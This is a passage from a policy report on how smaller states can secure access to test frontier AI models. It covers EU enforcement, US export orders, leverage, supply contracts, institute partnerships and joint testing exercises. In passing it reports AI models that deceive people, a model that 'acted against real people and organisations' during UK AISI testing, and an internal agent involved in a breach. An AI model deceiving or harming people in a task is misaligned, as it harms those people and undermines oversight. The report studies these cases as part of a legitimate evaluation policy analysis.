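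The early evidence partly contradicts Leicht. The Commission began enforcing the rules on models on time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both answered its questions. But answering questions takes little effort, and Leicht predicts trouble when enforcement becomes burdensome. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would test that prediction much better. He also concedes that his criticisms apply least to the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, who warns that the Trump administration may treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it did with the EU's rules on digital markets. Schwab and colleagues say the published record can't yet show whether the sceptics are right, because existing inventories often list a state's AI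 rules without recording which duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force.

A duty to give access is also less intrusive than most of what Leicht criticizes. He anticipates the reply that such laws only set terms for entering a market, and answers that a law regulates development in practice if a company must change how it develops AI to comply. This answer is convincing for rules on how safe a model must be, but less so for inspection, because a developer can give testers access without building a different model. His objection therefore applies more to Article 93, which can force changes, than to Articles 91 and 92.

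His alternative also requires information. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks has to know what the newest models can do, and early access is one of the best ways to find out. It might get that access by agreement, but it would then have the same problem the EU had in April.

### Different paperwork for different markets

Another objection is that one state's law may do little to help other states. Companies rebuilt the systems that handle personal data to comply with the GDPR, and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI is different because the model, which is the expensive part, can stay the same everywhere while the documents vary. A developer can give European regulators a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum, since producing two sets of paperwork costs little.

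The main reply, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to Iradukunda (2025), is that signatories would apply the EU code's safety standards worldwide, because the safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate version for each market would be expensive. This seems right for safeguards trained into a model, but it doesn't help with access, since a developer can give the AI Office access to a model and still refuse an institute in Nairobi.

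A smaller state could still benefit if the AI Office shared its results, because a dangerous ability the Office finds in a model is normally present wherever that model is used. But the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the Office can share. The small burden of paperwork also partly supports the case for legislating, because a developer is unlikely to leave a worthwhile market over documents it has already written for the EU.

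### When two governments give opposite orders

The EU has not yet had to enforce its access powers against an American export order. At the time of the June directive, the Commission's powers would not take effect for another 51 days. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown also meant that European customers were no longer using a model their regulator couldn't inspect.

A sharper conflict would arise if the US government let European customers keep a model but barred foreign governments from testing it. The developer could apply for an export licence, hand over only what the order didn't cover, or withdraw the model from the EU. If none of these worked, it would have to break one of the two laws, and it would almost certainly obey the American one. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its turnover and bar a model from the European market, but the US government has power over its offices, data centres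 and staff, and is often an important customer.

A Commission request for source code under Article 92 is the most likely to clash with American export rules, which apply less clearly to testing through an API. The Commission could therefore avoid many disputes by asking for API access first and requesting more only if it needs to.

An access law would be much more useful against informal pressure than against a formal order. If British law had required access in September, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that an informal request would not protect them from a fine. Under a formal order, the law would still give the developer a financial reason to apply for a licence, which Anthropic is not known to have done for UK AISI in June.

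## What smaller states can offer or withhold

Developers obey the EU's rules partly because they would lose too many customers by leaving its market. Most states' markets are too small to give them that leverage, so they need other ways to persuade developers, and sometimes the US government, to let them test frontier models.

### Leverage and reciprocity

Leverage is anything a state can offer or withhold that changes the decision of a developer or its home state. If OpenAI liked the skill of UK AISI's staff but would have let the institute test a model regardless, that skill wasn't leverage in that case. Outsiders rarely know what a developer would otherwise have done, so claims about leverage are hard to check.

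Reciprocity is an exchange in which each side gives because the other does, and would stop if the other stopped. For example, an institute reports flaws in a model, and the developer fixes them and then gives the institute its next model. Threatening a fine can also give a state leverage, but it isn't reciprocal. Reciprocity tends to last longer because both sides lose if it ends, but the state needs something to give for each exchange.

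Developers and their home governments want different things. A developer wants revenue, computing power, a good reputation and a model with fewer flaws. The US government wants secure American systems, exports and allied support against China. A state that can offer only what developers want can win over Anthropic and still lose access because the White House blocks it.

### When a developer will share

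Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let a foreign institute test an unreleased model. Let *F* be the value of the institute's findings, *G* the value of goodwill, and *M* the sales the developer would gain or keep only by agreeing. On the other side, *C* is the cost of staff time and computing, *p* is the probability that secrets leak or the test goes wrong, and *D* is the damage if that happens. The developer shares if

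*F* + *G* + *M* > *C* + *pD*

and the home state permits it.

The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars. Both states have the same market, but only State A has a strong institute. "Deep access" means access to a model with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible.

| | State A, deep access | State B, deep access | State B, prompts and outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (*F*) | 6 | 0.2 | 0 |
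| Goodwill (*G*) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sales that depend on access (*M*) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Staff and computing (*C*) | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss (*pD*, with *D* = 300) | 3 (*p* = 1%) | 12 (*p* = 4%) | 0.3 (*p* = 0.1%) |
| Net gain to the developer | +5 | −10.8 | +1.5 |

The developer gives State A deep access and refuses it to State B, but readily offers State B shallow access. Many published agreements also provide only shallow access.

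Better security alone wouldn't get State B deep access. If State B cut the risk to 1%, the same as State A's, the developer would still lose $1.8 million by giving it that access. State B would also have to raise the value of its findings above $2 million.

An export order makes the calculation irrelevant, but an informal request from the home state works more like an extra cost. In September, according to Politico's account in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, developers had to choose between refusing UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. If the developer in the example saw a 20% chance that defying the request would cost it $50 million, it would subtract $10 million and refuse State A too.

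The formula leaves out many factors, such as whether a developer's staff believe in outside testing, and developers are unlikely to assign a value to goodwill. It still helps identify which term a given source of leverage changes.

### Testing skill and classified knowledge

A good institute finds flaws that a developer might otherwise learn about from attackers. Government testers may also know things about weapons or hostile states that a company can't. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes UK AISI's teams as a mix of researchers and national security experts. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that very few organisations besides the institute had been able to use both Mythos and Fable ahead of their release.

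However, a developer can often get the same help from its own government. US agencies also have classified knowledge, and their agreements with developers already cover testing in classified environments. If CAISI has already found a flaw, a British report of the same flaw adds little. A small state may therefore do better to specialise, as South Korea does with its tests in Korean, than to build a smaller version of UK AISI.

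### Customers and government contracts

A government can offer a developer public contracts, or make testing a condition of them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a commercial interest in not cutting off foreign customers. But the June directive overrode that interest within hours.

Even a very large customer may be unable to change a developer's position. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, even after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 24 March. Testing access is a much smaller request, so a state might still secure it through purchasing.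 But a state with a few million people shouldn't expect its contracts to outweigh anything the company cares about strongly.

Buying also creates dependence. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, has warned that Britain risks becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). A government has the most leverage before it signs a contract, because once a health service relies on one company's model, the government can't credibly threaten to stop buying.

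### Sites and power for data centres

Computing power is scarce enough to affect who gets a model. In April 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120. One reason, The Next Web reports, was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without degrading the federal government's access. American companies may also find it harder to build data centres at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which Americans' opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. A state with spare electricity and land therefore has something developers need.

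The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in using this. It secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Kenya offers foreign partners geothermal power. Woodward and Rogoyski don't mention a right to test models in either case.

The Emirati deal also shows the main weakness of this kind of leverage. The chips are American, so the host needs the US government's consent before it can offer a useful site, and the US government can attach its own conditions. Once the site is built, the developer has money tied up in the host country, which should strengthen the host's position. But the host could use this leverage only by threatening to close a facility that its own economy may rely on by then.

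### Chip-making inputs

The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, the technology for printing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacturing of those chips. Without these companies, American developers couldn't keep expanding. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that states use such strengths in negotiations over AI access.

They don't cite a case in which the Netherlands or Taiwan has done so. The EU, which includes the Netherlands, still had to wait from April to September for access to a Mythos model, and none of the accounts of its talks mentions ASML.

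States that control chip-making have good reasons to be cautious about using it as leverage. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American components. A threat to stop supplying chips over one model test would also be hard to believe, because the state would lose far more by carrying it out than it would gain from the test. Repeated coercion also drives customers to build alternatives, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, drawing on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Control of chip-making would be more useful as one item in a broad trade negotiation, where it could influence the US government as well as developers. Almost no other state has comparable leverage.

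### Public criticism

Criticism has led to some of the clearest concessions of 2026. OpenAI, for example, promised Australia faster incident notices and gave Canada access to its protocols, and neither country had to pass a law first.

Few smaller states can get as much attention as Britain. On 30 November, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and wants an agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

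However, a developer can abandon a promise once press coverage fades, and a home state may not care about foreign criticism. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The French president warned in the summer that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The US did lift its controls, but nothing public links that decision to his warning. Criticism can also erode the goodwill that voluntary testing depends on, so an institute may want to leave criticism to ministers and parliament.

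### Another supplier or an open-weight model

In April, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to about 50 organisations, OpenAI released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders. This competition may have encouraged Anthropic to offer ENISA access at the end of May, although the EU had also been lobbying the company.

A second supplier is more useful to a government that wants to protect its networks than to one that wants to test a particular model. The Next Web describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as worse than Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, but defenders can still benefit greatly from it. An institute that wants to know what Mythos would do can't find out by testing GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both companies also answer to the US government, so a state can use the competition between them as leverage only while Washington allows it.

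Open-weight models avoid that problem but are some months behind the frontier. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could gain leverage by building on them and massively expanding its data centres. Its existing public capacity is small. Woodward and Rogoyski put the power use of Isambard-AI, the centrepiece of Britain's public AI computing, at roughly 5 megawatts; a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

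### How far expertise protected Britain

TIME's history of UK AISI suggests that the institute's access to models came before the expertise that supporters often credit for it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street and agreed to let government experts test their newest models before release. Six months later, Sunak turned this team of experts into an institute with £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The team had no testing record when the companies agreed, so they must have had other reasons. They may have expected the team to be good, or simply wanted good relations with a government that was about to host the first AI safety summit.

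Expertise probably helped the institute keep its access. By January 2025, it had tested 16 models, some before release. Early access also helps an institute build expertise, because it attracts good researchers. At the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle described the team's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with developers.

The White House nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold back their new models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The stated reason was the security of American systems, and the reports don't suggest that anyone doubted the institute's competence. More skill would have given developers a stronger reason to share their models but would not have removed the American objection.

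Reports agree that lobbying preceded the October reversal. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan, the AI minister, attributed the reversal to weeks of work with the US government and developers, from a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the UN General Assembly. It is plausible that diplomacy restored access, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and ministers have an interest in taking the credit.

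There are at least two other explanations. The White House had asked developers to wait only until US agencies had tested the models, so the delay might have ended anyway once testing finished. The administration may also have been softening its position more generally. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that Trump's new AI task force had just said developers must report security incidents.

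Neither government has disclosed whether Britain offered anything in return, or whether the institute's record came up in the talks. The extent of the lost access is also unclear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report that the institute regained access to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October, Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so he didn't clarify what had happened with OpenAI and Anthropic.

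This secrecy predates the dispute. In January, a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Refusing to say may protect relations with developers, but it also keeps other states from learning what access British expertise has secured.

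According to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), a House of Commons committee has since warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". Two published strategies try to address this kind of dependence, though both mainly concern using frontier models rather than testing them.

### Leicht's import deals

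Anton Leicht opposes trying to regulate foreign developers and wants smaller states to prepare better for importing AI instead. Leicht argues that they need models close to the frontier because companies with weaker AI may lose business to foreign rivals, officials may be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers will have near-frontier tools whatever a government decides.

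He doesn't think smaller states can build frontier models themselves, because even their most ambitious plans would only match what America had a year earlier. National champions such as Mistral can be useful, but he warns against forcing public bodies to use inferior products just to keep those companies in business.

He also distrusts the usual ways of importing AI. Open models are normally a generation behind, and their developers may stop publishing them. Ordinary API customers usually can't enforce the conditions of their access. He proposes "compute for access" instead, in which a government supports data-centre construction and signs a long-term framework agreement with a major developer. The government would get capabilities it negotiated directly, and local companies that buy from the same developer would get guarantees. He cites OpenAI's Stargate projects as a limited version. He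 considers the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled, the closest example.

Leicht matches the protection to the danger:

| Danger | What the supplier does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Raises prices or supplies weaker models | Software and data centres that work with several suppliers' models |
| Shortage | Diverts computing power to customers or projects it values more | Inference in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centres |
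| Cutoff | Ends access altogether | Secure domestic systems for national security work, and an allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback |

The measures against exploitation and shortage are sensible and fairly ordinary. The measures against a cutoff are much weaker, as Leicht partly admits. He calls a cutoff a nuclear option that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. The June directive suggests that the threat of losing credibility deters governments less than he hopes, since the US government ended all foreign access to two models in a single evening. Spreading inference across several countries wouldn't have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order bound the developer.

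### Woodward and Rogoyski's programme

Woodward and Rogoyski worry more about a cutoff, and propose a layered programme so that losing one supplier would weaken a state's defences but not remove them.

Under one proposal, governments would negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy and defence supplies. The US would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and provide remedies. States would also be able to run models on computers they control, at least for government and critical infrastructure. Important organisations would use two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese. They would also keep an open-weight model in reserve on local machines, since a foreign government could close a hosting service as easily as an API. Staff would regularly practise switching to the reserve model.

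Small states can share the cost by pooling computing power with their neighbours. They also need people who can evaluate and run the models, and incentives for those people to stay. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting ordinary security, such as patching and careful handling of passwords. They think a poor state would almost certainly get more protection from spending a pound on ordinary security than on training models.

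The guarantees are the weakest layer, as the example of GPS shows. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because it couldn't fully trust American assurances. Guarantees about AI would have the same problem, so a state should assume they could fail. They would still be worth having, since a duty to consult might have given Britain and the EU some warning in June.

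Under both strategies, smaller states shouldn't try to train frontier models, but the strategies differ over China. Leicht thinks America should remain the preferred partner, although he accepts that some states may gain by playing both sides. Having two home states, as Woodward and Rogoyski prefer, gives better protection against an American order, but it might be hard to combine with a deal like the Emirati one.

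### What a state of five million could do

Woodward and Rogoyski give only rough cost ranges. The table shows a plausible figure from each range divided by five million people.

| Part of the programme | Assumed cost | Cost per person | Could the state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference for sensitive work | $100 million | $20 | Yes |
| Testing team and specialist training | $20 million a year | $4 a year | Yes, if it can recruit |
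| One fine-tuned model for the national language | $5 million | $1 | Yes |
| Guarantees of access from the US | Mostly diplomatic | – | Probably not |
| Basic cyber resilience | No estimate | – | Yes |

A smaller state can afford a testing team, but the cost is high for its population. UK AISI costs about $1.30 per British resident a year. At that rate, a state of five million would spend about $6 million, less than CAISI's $10 million. To reach $20 million, it would have to spend three times as much per person as Britain, and it would then have to compete with the salaries developers pay.

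Smaller states can afford to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 costs $3–5 billion, so 64 would cost roughly $2–3 million at the same price per chip. A cluster of 64 would be enough for an institute's experiments, but not for a whole civil service.

Basic resilience should come first, because it doesn't depend on anyone's permission. The Tribune reports that Narayan said Britain's central monitoring service had cut the time it took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A state of five million people could set up a similar service long before it had a testing team.

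Smaller states cannot afford to build large data centres with public money. A one-gigawatt centre costs nearly $40 billion, or about $8,000 per person in a country of five million. A state with cheap electricity can still attract a foreign company to build one. Leicht's list of places to run models includes Norway, which has fewer than six million people. A state with neither cheap power nor a special skill in testing models would have little to offer on its own, and would need partners to negotiate any guarantee of access.

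### Testing and incident rights in supply deals

Neither Leicht nor Woodward and Rogoyski cite a supply deal that gives the buyer a right to test an unreleased model or to receive incident reports. Leicht's proposed agreements cover the supply of capabilities to governments and companies, but not evaluation or incident notices. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that contracts require notice before a supplier withdraws a model, and a transition period afterwards, "where these can be obtained". Users who lost access in June had no contractual remedy.

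Supply contracts seem to be a missed opportunity for smaller states, especially for obtaining incident data. Cloud customers commonly negotiate notice of security breaches, so a government could ask for something similar from an AI supplier. Unlike most memoranda of understanding, a supply contract is enforceable in court. It could require the developer to report within 72 hours any incident involving its models and the state's public bodies, and name the national institute as a recipient.

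A clause limited to the product on sale would not have applied to the Medicare breach, which involved an internal OpenAI agent, so the contract would have to cover the developer's internal models and every public body.

Testing rights would be harder to get. A government could reasonably ask to test the version it is buying before using it, and Japan already requires such tests for generative AI in government. A developer would be less willing to hand over an unreleased model without safeguards to win a contract, for the reasons in the hypothetical example above. A contract also could not override an order from the developer's home state.

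A government might get incident notices sooner through a contract than through a law. Britain is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, points out that the plans contain "no obligation on AI developers" and might apply only to the operators of essential services. A ministry about to sign a large contract with OpenAI or Anthropic could ask for incident notices now.

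## Relying on larger partners and acting together

A government that can't get access from a developer can turn to another government that already has it. Canada, for example, could ask Britain what UK AISI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Britain might want to answer but not be free to, because the developer, the United States or another ally may have a say in what it shares.

### What one government can pass to another

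| What the partner passes on | What the recipient can do with it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Run its own tests | The developer's permission covers one institute, and the home state may object |
| Raw results, such as transcripts of test runs | Check the partner's conclusions and look for things it missed | Transcripts can reveal test questions and ways round safeguards |
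| A written judgement | Brief ministers and warn others | The recipient has to take it on trust |
| Test tools | Test any model it can reach | Some tests contain dangerous or secret material |
| Incident reports | Protect possible victims and look for patterns | The developer, the victim or a reporting law may restrict disclosure |

Contracts with developers can limit most of these arrangements. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to share information across all their work, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). If UK AISI has promised OpenAI to keep a finding confidential, that promise takes priority over its agreement to share information with the American institute.

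Governments also classify results that draw on secret intelligence or would help someone build a weapon. Only people with security clearance may then read them, and only on approved computers. A new institute may have neither cleared staff nor approved computers. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely. France, Japan and Kenya also have institutes but are outside the group.

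Intelligence services normally share material on the condition that recipients don't pass it on without the producer's consent. Suppose Britain gives Canada a judgement that relies partly on an American finding. Canada would need Britain's permission to share it with Kenya, and Britain would need America's. Without this rule, governments would share much less, because they couldn't control where their secrets went. But each extra government in the chain can refuse or take a week to answer, which is a serious drawback during an incident.

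Access is the hardest thing for an institute to share with its partners, because it can't transfer permission that a developer gave to the institute's own staff. Exchanging staff is probably the closest substitute. A Canadian on secondment to UK AISI could help test an unreleased model even if Canada had no agreement with the developer. That person would go home with useful experience but might not be allowed to discuss the results.

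Test tools are the easiest to share, since the institute that wrote them usually owns them. But UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish a test's aim and method but withhold cyber and weapons datasets and successful jailbreaks. Withholding them is meant to reduce misuse and contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and the model scores well because it has seen the answers.

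A written judgement is probably the most realistic request for most small institutes. It can be short and leave out the dangerous details, but it should state the terms of access so that the recipient can tell a reassuring result from a weak test.

### What remains of the UK–US partnership

The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States is modest. The two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluation, do research together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". The published summary does not entitle either institute to share the other's access to unreleased models. But UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* mentions plans to "share model access", so the full text may go further.

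In practice, developers have kept control of what each institute sees. UK AISI acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the non-public tools and details for the two institutes' work on safeguards. The partnership presumably helped the testers share what they learned, but they still needed the developers' consent for access.

The broader Technology Prosperity Deal followed in September 2025 and also covers nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* includes a plan to use the two countries' expertise in metrology (the science of measurement) and evaluations to encourage adoption of AI and improve collective security. The deal has since stalled, but the institutes have continued to work together.

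Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the best recent evidence of this. Cooperation was easy in that case because the model was Chinese and already available to customers, and both governments wanted to know how good it was. It is harder with American models. Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, and the partnership did not prevent it. The Americans could have softened the effect by sharing CAISI's findings with the British in the meantime, but there is no public sign that they did.

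The same week the request became public, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new partnership with the United States on using AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The US government was apparently willing to help an ally use AI for defence while restricting that ally's access to new models for testing.

### Britain as the larger partner

Other states see Britain as a possible source of help, especially since it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Later that month, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her saying that many countries wanted to "learn some of the lessons from what AISI is doing". She promised to publish best practice on evaluation in July,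 and said the plan wouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

The July guidance did appear, as a joint document of the international network described below. Canada is the clearest case of closer cooperation with a country Kendall named. In October, it renewed a partnership with Britain from May 2024. The two governments plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods, and will work on common security standards, but they will only "explore" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. By October, Kendall had lost her post because the government had abolished her department in the summer, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

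Britain has a similar memorandum of understanding with Australia. ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* reports that the two institutes will share insights on AI capabilities, study emerging risks and develop best practice for testing. The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible.

On 30 November, Burnham went further and offered the "capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries in general, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could help a new institute a great deal, since it takes years to build a good cyber range or learn how to interpret a strange result. But Britain cannot offer the models themselves, because they belong to the developers. A state that relies on Britain for information about frontier models also takes on Britain's dependence on Washington. If UK AISI loses early access, its partners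 lose the benefit too, and they have even less say in getting it back.

### The international network and its joint tests

The international network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, which have since run three joint testing exercises. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", and Britain became the coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

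Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held their first testing exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. They tested one model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company of that name). The network used the pilot to discuss how differences in method affect results, and drew lessons about procedure rather than the model.

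Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members tested two models on about 1,500 tasks with some 1,200 tools, in nine languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who spoke the languages checked those judgments.

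UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of the two agents passed about 57% of the safety tasks in its best language, and the other passed about 35% in its best language. Pass rates had reached about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation, but the two exercises are only roughly comparable because they used different models and topics, and the agents had few guardrails. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, than in the other languages, though not for every model or type of task.

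The model judges' errors matter more to a small institute, which may be tempted to use a model instead of human reviewers to save on staff. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient, so an institute that relied on them would tend to report that an agent was safer than it was.

Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. This may not hold for stronger models, as Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in UK AISI's own tests. The testers also found that faults in the virtual machines had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models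 failed. Better models would probably have worked around the faults, but the scores may still be too low.

The members split the work. Kenya, Canada and South Korea analysed the cyber transcripts without running the tests themselves, and Kenya and France wrote new tasks for the other part. A small institute could gain practical experience this way with few resources.

The network learned little about new frontier models from the three exercises. The two cyber models, one of the two agents and one of the two judges were open, so anyone could already download them. UK AISI doesn't name the closed models, and no published account of the exercises mentions an unreleased one. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

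In July 2026, the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's best performance, and what records to keep. France's institute also published advice that evaluators with few resources should first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

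### Why extra partners help only so much

A smaller state that wants information about a new American model can ask the developer for access or get results from a partner. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the US government blocks foreign access with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, a direct request succeeds with probability 0.5 and the partner route with probability 0.7, independently of each other.

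With both routes, the chance that at least one works is

0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.68.

The product 0.5 × 0.3 is the chance that both fail even though the US government has allowed access. Adding more partners, each as good as the first, gives the following results.

| Routes | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Direct request only | 0.40 |
| One partner only | 0.56 |
| Direct request and one partner | 0.68 |
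| Direct request and two partners | 0.76 |
| Direct request and three partners | 0.79 |

The first partner adds 28 percentage points, the second about eight and the third under three. The total cannot exceed 0.8 however many partners a state has, because an American block closes all the routes at once. A state that treated the routes as fully independent would combine 0.40 and 0.56 and overestimate the total for the first two routes at 0.74.

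If the state and its allies could persuade Washington to cut the risk of a block from 0.2 to 0.1, the original two routes would give 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, about the same as adding a second partner. This is a good reason to negotiate for advance notice and exemptions.

The example probably still overstates the value of the partner route. A developer can deny access to both the state and its partner, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. In the extreme case, the direct request would succeed only when the partner route did too, so the chance of success with both would be 0.56, the same as with the partner alone. The calculation also treats a partner's report as equal to testing the model, which it usually isn't.

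The state can exceed this ceiling only through a route that doesn't depend on the United States. Suppose a model from another country has a 50% chance of being good enough to answer the state's question, whatever Washington does. The total chance of success then rises to 1 − 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84. A Chinese open-weight model may already be good enough for some questions, though not for questions about how the American model behaves.

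### A multinational developer

Some researchers think smaller states should build such a model together. In *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 article for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a country like Sweden must otherwise either adopt foreign models and accept that someone else may restrict them, or limit their use and fall behind economically and militarily.

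Under the proposal, a small group of countries would start by sharing the costs and main decisions, and others would join later. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while other members could provide computing power or specialised data. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how it trained them. The computer chips wouldn't all need to be in one country, because newer distributed training techniques allow a single model to be trained across data centres in several countries.

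Owning a developer would give states a say in how its models are trained. An institute with excellent access may discover that a model deceives people, but only the developer can change what it rewards in training. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to UK AISI's July accident with Mythos 5, in which the model acted against real people and organisations. A developer's owners could address such behaviour before anyone tested the finished model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede, however, that a multinational partnership wouldn't automatically put safety first.

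The practical obstacles are large. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap through 2030. Distributed training lets members combine the chips they have, but the partnership would still have to buy more from abroad. No one has yet demonstrated its newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.

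But the main objection for a national institute is that it would learn little about other developers' models from guaranteed access to the partnership's. Swedes would still be exposed to attacks by OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents. If the partnership's model were weaker than American models, Swedish companies would keep using the American ones, and the institute would still need to test them. So the proposal is more useful as insurance against a cutoff than as a way to judge foreign models.

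### A US-led project and joint bargaining

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies build frontier models together. His example is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds and several allies help to pay for. Allies could contribute chips, energy and talent, and share the cost of training, which he thought could require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment by 2030.

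Belfield compares this plan on seven criteria with private development and with an American government project. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

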